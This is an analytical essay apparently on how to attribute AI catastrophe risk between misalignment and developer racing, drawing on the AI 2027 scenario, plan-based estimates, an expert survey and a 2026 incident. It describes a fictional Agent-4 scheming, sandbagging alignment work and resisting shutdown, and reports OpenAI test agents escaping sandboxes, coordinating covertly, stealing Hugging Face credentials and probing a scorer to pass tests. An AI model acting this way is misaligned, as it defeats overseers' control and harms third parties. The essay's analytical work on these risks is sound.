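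Counting published risks doesn't solve this problem. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database compiled from other people's classifications, coded each risk by whether its source presented it as the result of a decision or action by a human or by an AI system. It coded 42 percent of risks as AI, 38 percent as human and 20 percent as other. These figures describe how people write about AI risk, and the two-laboratory case could be coded as either AI or human, depending on who wrote it up.

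There are still good reasons to keep a separate category for structural risks. Some dangers involve neither a misaligned system nor a malicious user, such as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI that can track hidden nuclear missiles. A company that listed only misuse and misalignment might overlook them. Categories also affect who does the work, since organisations tend to make people responsible for a kind of risk rather than for a perspective. DeepMind's plan excludes structural risks, but naming them shows readers that somebody else needs to handle them.

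Clarke and Whittlestone don't completely reject this. They accept that a writer could define structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, provided the writer says so and admits the boundary is vague. One of them later became more sceptical, writing that it was unclear what "mostly" structural meant and that the extra categories were probably confusing. This scepticism seems too pessimistic about clear cases like the nuclear one, but fair about the two-laboratory case, where people would still argue about shares if they used the label "mostly structural".

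### Ngo's proposal to merge misuse and misalignment

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued that people should stop separating misuse from misalignment, a distinction nearly everyone else accepts. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that first instruction, the events may look just like those caused by a system that chose the harmful goal without being told.

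Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps as well. Monitoring users requires much the same equipment as monitoring AI systems. Detecting a system that will turn against its developers is similar to detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change its behaviour. For governments, he argues, who is involved matters more. The threat of terrorists with biological weapons is a reason to restrict access to AI models, but if the main threat is from states, which will have powerful AI anyway, open models might help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned system on one remote server is a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

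He therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to take power illegitimately. Outsiders often wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

This is sensible advice for people trying to stop such a group, but merging the two categories could hide a conflict between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can only use a powerful system for their own ends if it reliably does what they want. They think alignment methods without this drawback could exist. Researchers need to measure the two risks separately to look for them.

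Ngo's term also doesn't settle the two-laboratory case. Neither laboratory was trying to seize power illegitimately, so the "coalition" might contain only the AI system and anyone it later recruited. The race would be part of the background to the attempt to take power. That hardly matters for stopping the system, but it matters a great deal for preventing another laboratory from building the same thing.

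### Which scheme for which job

If a system is already outside human control, emergency planners need to know how far it has spread and whether anyone can stop it. They can start responding without knowing the cause, so the outcome-based definition used by Bengio and colleagues suits them best. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its response framework on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The rivalry that led to the release would not affect that assessment, though it might affect whether competitors agreed to help.

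The amplifier approach of *The AI Risk Spectrum* is the most useful for ranking dangers because it avoids counting the same catastrophe twice, but a factor outside its main list can easily look secondary. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and they propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Their scheme may be more useful to a government considering those measures, as long as it doesn't add together the risks under each heading.

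Critch and Russell come closest to what a court or an inquiry needs, since they ask who built the system and what the builders expected. An inquiry would also have to ask what the developers should have known, and it shouldn't overlook the recklessness of individual laboratories just because many were reckless.

DeepMind's areas are a good guide to technical work for a company's safety team, because a misaligned system needs much the same monitoring whether or not a race produced it. The first description of structural risk is most useful for checking whether making the company's own system safe would be enough. It would not be enough if several rivals were about to release systems with the same flaw. The company would then also need to share its safety methods, press for common rules or persuade its rivals to wait.

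## How much of the risk depends on effort: AI 2027 and estimates by plan

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, is written as a story whose central decision is whether to wait when a rival is close behind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, up to a vote in October 2027, then splits into one ending in which AI kills everyone and another in which humans stay in control. Because the endings share a starting point, comparing them seems to neatly separate the risk that comes from too little effort from the risk that comes from alignment being hard.

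### The vote on Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's best system by September 2027 is Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it. The reader knows that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas.

OpenBrain's staff have only indirect evidence about whether Agent-4 is misaligned. It gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming, in which a system hides its aims and works against its developers.

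None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming, because the probes give false alarms and the experiments show only that OpenBrain would probably miss scheming if it were happening. Some people at the company also doubt that Agent-4 could do much harm while older models monitor it. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

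If OpenBrain carries on, it makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's, and officials come to rely on the successor for almost everything. China's best system is misaligned too. The two systems negotiate a deal that their governments believe is a peace treaty. The deal replaces both systems with a new one that inherits their aims. In mid-2030 the new system releases biological weapons and hunts down the survivors.

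If OpenBrain slows down, it brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who catch isolated copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies and shut it down. The replacement is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then makes five trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. By January 2028 the researchers have an aligned system. Humans stay in control, although a small committee of executives and officials holds most of that control.

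### What the two endings compare

Within the story, the vote is a clear but-for cause of the catastrophe. The race, however, is present in both endings. DeepCent is two months behind at the time of the vote, and voting to slow down doesn't end the competition. A few months later in the hopeful ending, the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The endings therefore compare more and less caution during a race, and neither shows what would have happened without one.

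To test the effect of the race, the story would need a third ending in which DeepCent was, say, two years behind. OpenBrain's leaders were interested in the safety team's proposal, so a longer lead might well have changed the vote. But they also hesitated because the evidence was circumstantial, which would have been just as true without a rival.

Later in the catastrophic ending, fear of losing no longer explains OpenBrain's behaviour well. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask "Why stop when we are winning?" to the president, who agrees. In Carlsmith's example, each side rushed because it expected the other to, but here OpenBrain rushes because it wants to win, even though China has offered to stop.

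A scenario with two branches can state a counterfactual very clearly because its writers decide what stays the same, but for that reason it is not evidence that the counterfactual is true. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the catastrophic ending of AI 2027 first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, so they then asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. Because they set out to write an ending in which humans succeed, the story can't show how often a vote to slow down would work. The scenario was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, which makes it a better guess than most, though the exercises also relied on participants' guesses.

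*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant from the same team at AI Futures Project, shows how sensitive the result is to the story's assumptions. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The White House makes the careful choice and orders the shutdown, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later spreads more copies around the world. The variant changes several assumptions at once (alignment is also slightly easier), so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Still, the vote in the original story could save everyone only because Agent-4 resisted so little.

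### What the team has revised

Most of the published corrections to *AI 2027* concern dates. In July 2025 the team pushed its median forecast for a "superhuman coder" back by a year and a half. The term means a system that can do any coding task the best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In November the team added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. In December it replaced a graph of coding ability because it had generated the original curve incorrectly.

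These corrections hardly affect the fork, which could just as well happen in 2030 or 2035. How long alignment takes matters more for attribution. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain gets from the vote to an aligned system in about three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher whose team wrote the story, now finds that hard to believe. "You think you can do all this in three months?" he asks in a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) excerpted, adding that he isn't sure even a decade would be enough.

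The hopeful ending was never a claim that three months would probably be enough, so this isn't quite a retraction. But if Kokotajlo is right, a vote to slow down would usually have ended in catastrophe too, and the outcome would depend much less on that one decision than the story suggests.

### How hard the problem might be

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the possible difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from trivial to impossible, with feats like building the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the same range more finely, according to which techniques would be enough to achieve alignment.

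Time and effort determine the outcome only in the middle of this range, where both endings of *AI 2027* take place. At the easy end, a developer has to be reckless to fail. At the impossible end, no safety work helps, and a race matters mainly because it can prevent rivals from agreeing to halt.

Nobody knows where on this scale the real problem lies, so the best anyone can do is spread their probability over the possible values of *n*, the years of work the system needs. Suppose that developers do *t* years of work and that a misaligned system always causes a catastrophe. Then the risk is

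P(*n* > *t*).

More effort lowers the risk only by the probability that *n* falls within the added effort. Going from one year of work to two helps a lot if *n* is probably between one and two, but hardly at all if *n* is almost certainly above thirty.

### Risk under stronger and weaker plans

One way to estimate how much effort matters is to compare the risk under plans that assume different amounts of political will. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt labels such plans with letters, and Plan A assumes the most.

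The fullest description of Plan A is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as another scenario. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the details in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each country audits the other's data centres. In the mid-2030s, both pause with systems about as capable as top human experts, keep those systems under tight control, and use them to work on alignment.

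Plan B includes options such as sabotaging a rival's projects. In Plan C, there is no deal with rivals, but the leading company is responsible, has a lead of 1 to 12 months, and is willing to use part of that lead for safety. In Plan D, the company may keep training stronger systems, and its safety team cannot stop it.

Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen give no number for Plan C, but the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* quotes them as calling a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". That could still mean less than 50 percent if there are several other outcomes. They expect companies to do something much less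 reasonable than Plan C.

If "more likely than not" means at least 50 percent, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk rises from 15 percent under Plan A to at least 50 percent under current conditions. The share of the current risk attributable to not following Plan A is then at least 70 percent. This figure is rough because the two estimates measure different things. A total catastrophe could be a nuclear war, and people could lose control of an AI system without a total catastrophe. But the gap is large enough that Kokotajlo clearly thinks most of the danger depends on what people do.

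It would be wrong to label the 15 points the technical risk or the other 35 the risk from racing.

### Low effort without a race

Besides stopping a race, Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their systems, which should speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. That would probably lower the risk even if nobody slowed down, so some of the 35 points come from secrecy. Companies keep secrets from competitors, but they also keep them for public relations, as Kokotajlo points out.

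Developers can also do too little safety work because they don't believe in the danger, and a monopolist could easily make that mistake too. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's general attitude is that its alignment techniques seem to work, so anyone who disagrees has to prove it. Most politicians and journalists in the story underestimate the technology, partly because few of them have seen the newest systems and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction.

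Some developers will stop early in good faith. Kokotajlo stresses that a misaligned system may understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needs to. If so, a laboratory can do *r* years of work, see no problems and wrongly conclude that *r* has reached *n*. The Chinese government's mistake in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is less innocent. It suspects that DeepCent's system is misaligned but talks itself into a quick alignment strategy that won't reduce performance. It does so partly out of wishful thinking and a shortage of experts, but also because of the race, since it wants a quick strategy because it can't risk falling further behind.

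Money is another reason to hurry. In the 2026 variant with three American companies, executives argue about releasing new agents before engineers have fixed the flaws. They mention the advantage of being first, which is a competitive motive, but they also need revenue to pay for more energy and computing power, as a company without rivals would. Weeks later, one company's agent removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The company responds by raising the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 percent. It still has competitors, so the level of competition doesn't determine how much effort a company puts into safety.

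Governments can also fail independently. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but don't get it because the president is on OpenBrain's side. Alexander stresses the opposite connection in his account of Plan A, where the US government realises that it has no control as long as the race continues. Both connections seem plausible. A race makes regulation harder, and weak regulation lets companies gain from racing, so it would be hard to assign each a separate share of the risk.

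Even the pressure from China may rest partly on a misjudgement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Greenblatt and Larsen similarly argue that if China advances mainly through leaked American models and methods, an early American slowdown would be "basically free", because China would slow down too. Mistaken fear of a rival still causes haste, but better information might correct it without a treaty.

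### The missing comparison

In Plan C, unlike Plan D, the leading company is willing to slow down, but its rivals stay close behind. In Plan A, the rivals slow down too. No plan describes a careless developer with no rivals, which is the case needed to isolate the effect of the race.

In the table below, the 15 percent is Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, and the other two numbers are invented.

| | Rivals close behind | No race |
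| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader willing to slow down | 40% | 15% |
| Leader unwilling to slow down | 60% | Unknown |

Suppose the world is in the bottom left corner. Plan A would cut the risk from 60 to 15 percent by both ending the race and changing the leader's attitude. Ending only the race would move the world to the unknown cell. The race's attributable share would be one sixth if the risk there is 50 percent, and two thirds if it is 20 percent. Comparing plans can't show what the risk in that cell is, just as the Uber investigation couldn't show how careful Uber would have been without competitors.

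Comparing Plan C with Plan A comes closer to isolating the risk that the race adds, because the leader is fairly responsible in both. But the difference is only the risk the race adds when the leader is responsible, and Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect the actual leader to behave that well.

### What is in the remaining 15 percent

Some of the risk that remains under Plan A also comes from competition, because the United States and China would still be rivals. Alexander says the plan's designers expect auditors to find at least 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume that each country hides the rest and uses them to train dangerous military AI, and they calculate that a hidden project would take more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

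The deal could also collapse. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If the race resumed after a few years of Plan A, it would go faster than before, because the world would have many more chips. To prevent this, the plan is that if the deal ended, data centres built since it began would be destroyed. That might work, but it could plausibly fail, and competition would be partly to blame for a catastrophe that followed, so some of the 15 points may well be due to the race.

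The size of the remainder also depends on which plan counts as the most careful possible. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't solve alignment. He hopes that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve it in a few years. If they couldn't, Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

A longer pause would presumably leave less risk of misalignment, but the total risk might not keep falling. Alexander lists several dangers of going too slowly. The deal has more time to collapse, hidden projects have more time to succeed, and cheaper chips and better algorithms gradually make dangerous systems easier to build in secret. The world would also wait longer for AI that might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war. So the 15 percent is the risk left by one compromise between the risk of misalignment and the dangers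 of delay.

People also disagree about which plans are realistic enough to count. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. A reader of its announcement objected that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving them private. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a plan in which a leading company pauses and lets its rivals overtake it while it works on safety methods to share with whoever wins, but they think chief executives would almost certainly refuse.

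These judgements change the attribution. Someone who thinks a deal with China is unrealistic might treat Plan C as the best available effort. With the invented numbers above, they would attribute 40 of the 60 points to the difficulty of alignment. Someone who takes Plan A seriously would attribute only 15. The two could agree about the technology and still disagree about how much of the risk is "technical", because they disagree about politics.

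### If every builder would fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction, however responsible they are. *The Problem* similarly argues that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but it takes a more optimistic view of politics, holding that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

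Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks it is probably impossible to align superintelligence at maximum speed, just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on safety. He mainly disagrees about how much a decade of careful work would help. The table compares his rough numbers with those of two invented people, an optimist and a pessimist whose views are meant to be close to those of Yudkowsky and Soares.

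| | Risk in a race | Risk after a careful decade | Share removed by care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 15% | 70% |
| Pessimist | 98% | 95% | 3% |

The optimist and Kokotajlo disagree a lot about how large the danger is but attribute about the same share of it to lack of care. The pessimist is the most worried of the three but attributes almost none of the danger to lack of care. A complete halt would remove nearly all of the misalignment risk in every row for as long as it lasted. Someone extremely pessimistic about alignment would therefore see a laboratory's safety budget as nearly irrelevant and politics as even more important.

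For the pessimist, the race matters only if it is the reason nobody stops, and it might not be. In *AI 2027*, after the leak about Agent-4, European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. In one of the two endings, the committee that oversees OpenBrain still votes to carry on. Ending the race would make a halt easier to agree on, but people might still want to build superintelligence to make money or cure diseases, particularly if they didn't believe the warnings.

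The phrase "current methods" leaves open the possibility that effort matters. Alexander hopes Plan A would give researchers the years they need to replace today's systems with more mathematical ones, whose safety they could prove. If they succeeded, a careful decade would reduce the risk by producing different methods, and the pessimist's 95 percent would be too high. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this without changing their view of what would happen if anyone built superintelligence today.

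Their view is hardest to reconcile with the two-laboratory case, which assumes that two years of safety work would have been enough. If they are right about current methods, the researchers at both laboratories were wrong to believe this, and a laboratory with no rival would have finished both years of work and caused the same catastrophe a year later. Skipping the second year would still have been reckless, given what the researchers believed, but it would not have been a cause of the catastrophe.

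## How 272 experts ranked competition and misalignment

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both think the danger is high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues gathered a wider range of opinion by asking 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Misalignment and competition between developers are separate entries on the list, so the experts had to decide where a catastrophe like the two-laboratory case belonged.

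### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see each other's anonymized answers and reasons and may change their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and the extra rounds help clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question, though real disagreements can remain.

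The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. About 45 percent of the experts worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies building the most advanced AI. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 68 rated competition and 125 rated misalignment.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

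A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate an outcome by its most severe type of harm, so financial losses alone could make it catastrophic. One expert complained that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would qualify, even if AI was making society as a whole better off.

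The survey's threshold doesn't require any deaths, so its percentages can't be compared with Kokotajlo's estimates of total catastrophe. The press coverage didn't make the threshold fully clear. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the danger from AI with weapons abilities, or from AI that does mass harm, at one in five and said it "could kill millions".

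In an earlier survey, from 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett instead asked AI safety and governance researchers how likely various scenarios were, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. This separates the form a disaster might take from the chance that one happens, but it doesn't help classify a disaster that fits two of the scenarios.

### Almost the same chance of catastrophe

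The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the 2026 survey, plus misalignment.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
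| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or lower | About 17% | 9% |

Misalignment's chance of catastrophe fell by 8 points to 9 percent. Allowing for rounding, it must have started between 16 and 18 percent, which is practically the same as competition's 16.6 percent. Competition's 95 percent confidence interval, 12.0 to 21.6 percent, covers that whole range. With mitigations, misalignment is 2 points higher than competition, but this gap is probably also too small to mean much.

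Competition ties for first in mean severity, and misalignment is not in the top five. But the top five scores differ by only 0.05, so a risk could miss the list by a trivial amount.

Mean severity is also an odd way to rank catastrophes. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it is the average of five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by probability. Suppose one risk is equally likely to cause level 3 or level 4 harm, and another has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and is otherwise minor. The first scores 3.5 and the second 3.2, although the first can't cause a catastrophe. In the real results, false information likewise scores at least as high as misalignment despite a lower chance of catastrophe.

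Averages may misrepresent experts' views on misalignment more than on most risks. In their comments, some experts thought that current systems couldn't have goals of their own, while others expected a sudden catastrophe if misalignment occurred, so the average reflects almost nobody's opinion. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks where experts disagreed more, because there are no past cases on which to base the estimates.

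The ranking also depends on who answers. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, and neither competition nor misalignment made the top five. Specialists may understand the risk they study better than outsiders do, but they may also have chosen to study it because it worried them.

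### Where the two-laboratory case fits

The 24 risks come from the MIT-led AI risk repository, whose researchers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications into seven domains. Competition is in the domain for social, economic and environmental harm, and misalignment is in the one for failures of AI systems. Their definitions are less distinct than their separate domains suggest.

The two-laboratory case fits the survey's definition of competitive dynamics, a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". It also fits the definition of misalignment, which covers AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. It fits under dangerous capabilities too, since these may cause mass harm through misaligned systems, and arguably under governance failure, since regulators didn't stop the release.

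Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the categories should overlap. Their supplement says that the taxonomy's designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. But a footnote in the main text says that weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap in practice, and that the designers had only put each risk in its most relevant category. The footnote is more convincing, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both headings.

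The wording of the question leaves even more room for interpretation, because it asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. An expert could take "from" to mean any cause without which the harm wouldn't have happened, only the main cause, or only the last step before the harm. All three readings are reasonable, and they would lead to very different scores for something as early in the causal chain as a race.

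The written comments suggest that experts did read it differently, with two counting harms further down the causal chain and a third mostly leaving them to other entries. The participant who traced severe harms back to competition had updated their scores after reading other experts' comments. This person blamed competition for cutting corners on safety and for the pressure to pursue AI that improves itself. Another expert gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of causing catastrophe, partly because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. The third gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm, reasoning that other entries better captured its consequences.

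Experts also listed real deaths under more than one heading. One cited a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT as evidence of harm from competition, reasoning that rivalry pushes companies to keep users engaged. Another put suicides linked to dependence on chatbots under loss of human agency. Both could be right, but anyone adding up the scores might count the same death twice.

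Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the scores to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts for that probability and the risks are probably correlated. Readers are also likely to compare entries in the ranking, which can be misleading too.

### Three ways to count the same cases

Suppose the experts counted every case in which a race produces a misaligned system under both headings, and that these cases account for 8 percentage points of the risk of catastrophe. This number is invented, because the experts didn't estimate the overlap.

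| Counting rule | Misalignment | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | About 17% | 16.6% |
| Shared cases count only as misalignment | About 17% | 8.6% |
| Shared cases count only as competition | About 9% | 16.6% |
| Competition counts as a risk factor | About 17% | Scored by how much risk ending it would remove |

The second and third rows give opposite rankings, as in the earlier example with an 11 percent total, and here the differences are also large compared with the statistical uncertainty. If the overlap is more than 4.6 points, counting the shared cases only as misalignment puts the competition estimate below its confidence interval. That interval measures roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much it would change if everyone had followed the same counting rule.

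The result also depends on the assumption that experts counted the shared cases twice. If they had put all 8 points under competition alone, moving them to misalignment would raise misalignment to about 25 percent and lower competition to 8.6 percent. The comments suggest that experts used different rules, so the published averages probably mix answers based on different rules.

Treating competition as a risk factor avoids the argument over where to put the shared cases, but it requires an estimate of how much competition raises the risk, which the survey doesn't provide. The 16.6 percent would be too high if some of the catastrophes would have happened without a race, for instance because a laboratory with no rivals would have been just as careless. It would be too low if a race made other disasters more likely but experts recorded them under weapons or power centralization.

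Either error could decide the ranking. If a quarter of the 16.6 points would have remained without a race, ending the race would remove about 12 points, compared with about 17 for solving misalignment. But if ending the race also prevented another 6 points of disasters recorded elsewhere, it would remove about 18 and come out ahead. (The two totals overlap, as attributable shares do.)

The survey's data are public, so other researchers could check whether people who rated both risks scored one higher. That would be fairer than comparing two partly different groups, but it wouldn't show how many catastrophes each person counted under both risks. For that, the survey would have needed another question, such as how likely a misalignment catastrophe would be if developers had no rivals. The estimates by plan lack essentially the same comparison.

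### What the effect of mitigations shows

The two scenarios might seem to supply the missing number, because pragmatic mitigations reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by almost 60 percent and from misalignment by a little under half. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results, ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity.

But the mitigation scenario doesn't end competition, and the reduction in competition's own score doesn't show how much safer everything else would become if the race stopped. Like Greenblatt's plans, the scenarios combine several changes. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid influencing the experts, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

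The same policy may also have lowered both scores. One expert who rated misalignment expected much of the reduction to come from slower AI progress and from rules requiring laboratories to adopt basic internal security. Another, who rated competition, suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company, police one another through it and collaborate on safety research. Either proposal could both ease the race and make misalignment less likely, so misalignment's 8-point reduction should not be read as the benefit of better technical work.

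Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the high scores fell most: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or high scores may have further to fall. The last explanation can't fully account for competition, whose score fell by about as many points as the score for dangerous capabilities, although it started 5 points lower. Perhaps the experts thought that modest cooperation could achieve a lot. The expert who proposed the insurance company was optimistic about industry but less certain about rivalry between countries.

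### Who should do something about it

The survey also asked experts to rate how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 both for developers of general-purpose AI and for "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. The median for people affected by AI was mostly 2 or 3.

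The choice between misalignment and competition probably matters much less here than for the severity ranking. Krueger worried that calling a catastrophe an accident would excuse developers, and Shah had the same worry about calling it "structural". These experts seem to have held developers highly responsible under almost any label. However, they were rating responsibility for dealing with a future risk, not blame for a disaster that has already happened.

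The survey's definition of responsibility also combined three things: an obligation to take the lead, the skills and resources to act, and a causal contribution to the harm. A government could score highly on the first two without having caused the harm. One expert objected to giving governance actors a high rating for AI fraud, comparing it to holding judges responsible for crimes. This expert thought governance actors should make sure that those properly responsible deal with the problem. Others thought governments were at least as responsible as companies because protecting the public is ultimately the government's duty. A single score from 1 to 5 can't show that both sides might agree about what governments should do.

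Saeri and colleagues argue that disagreement over responsibility is largely normative. Better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but not whether a company that supplies computing power should be held responsible for harm done by other people's AI systems. That depends on how much weight one gives to near and distant causes.

This seems mostly right, though some of the disagreement is factual. In the comments on discrimination, for example, one expert held infrastructure providers highly responsible because they influence which models and bias checks their customers can afford. Another saw no way to hold them responsible without giving up privacy. Researchers could investigate how much control these companies have.

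In the two-laboratory case, the normative problem is hardest for parties further from the release. A cloud company that rented computing power to the laboratory and an investor who pressed for an early launch might each pass the but-for test, but even a complete record of their decisions wouldn't determine how much responsibility each should bear. The laboratory is easier to judge because it was involved in both the near and the distant causes: it built the system, skipped the second year of work and took part in the race.

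MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, concludes that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while everyone shares the benefit. That is a sound economic argument, but the ratings alone don't establish it, because the survey didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

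Competition could weaken both of the groups that the experts held most responsible, developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues point out that it puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and also gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. The high ratings for both groups therefore don't mean that one can be relied on if the other fails.

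## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face: the incident and California's lawsuit

The surveyed experts disagreed more about misalignment than about some other risks, partly because they had no past cases to judge from. In July 2026, eight months after the survey closed, there was at least a small case. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

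The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and OpenAI shut the test down on 20 July. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it raises much the same question as the two-laboratory case, with far better evidence. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, the company had left off safeguards that would probably have stopped them, and California is now suing it for putting speed ahead of safety.

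### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble.

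Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had all failed to solve 198 of the 898, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for a way around them. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed in the messages. The agents then used weaknesses in the service to reach the internet.

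The main outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt, whose graded plans were discussed earlier, to OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned work to many of the others, which often delegated parts of it. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences.

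Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw, and to fail them if they hadn't. They thought Hugging Face was a good place to look for clues. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

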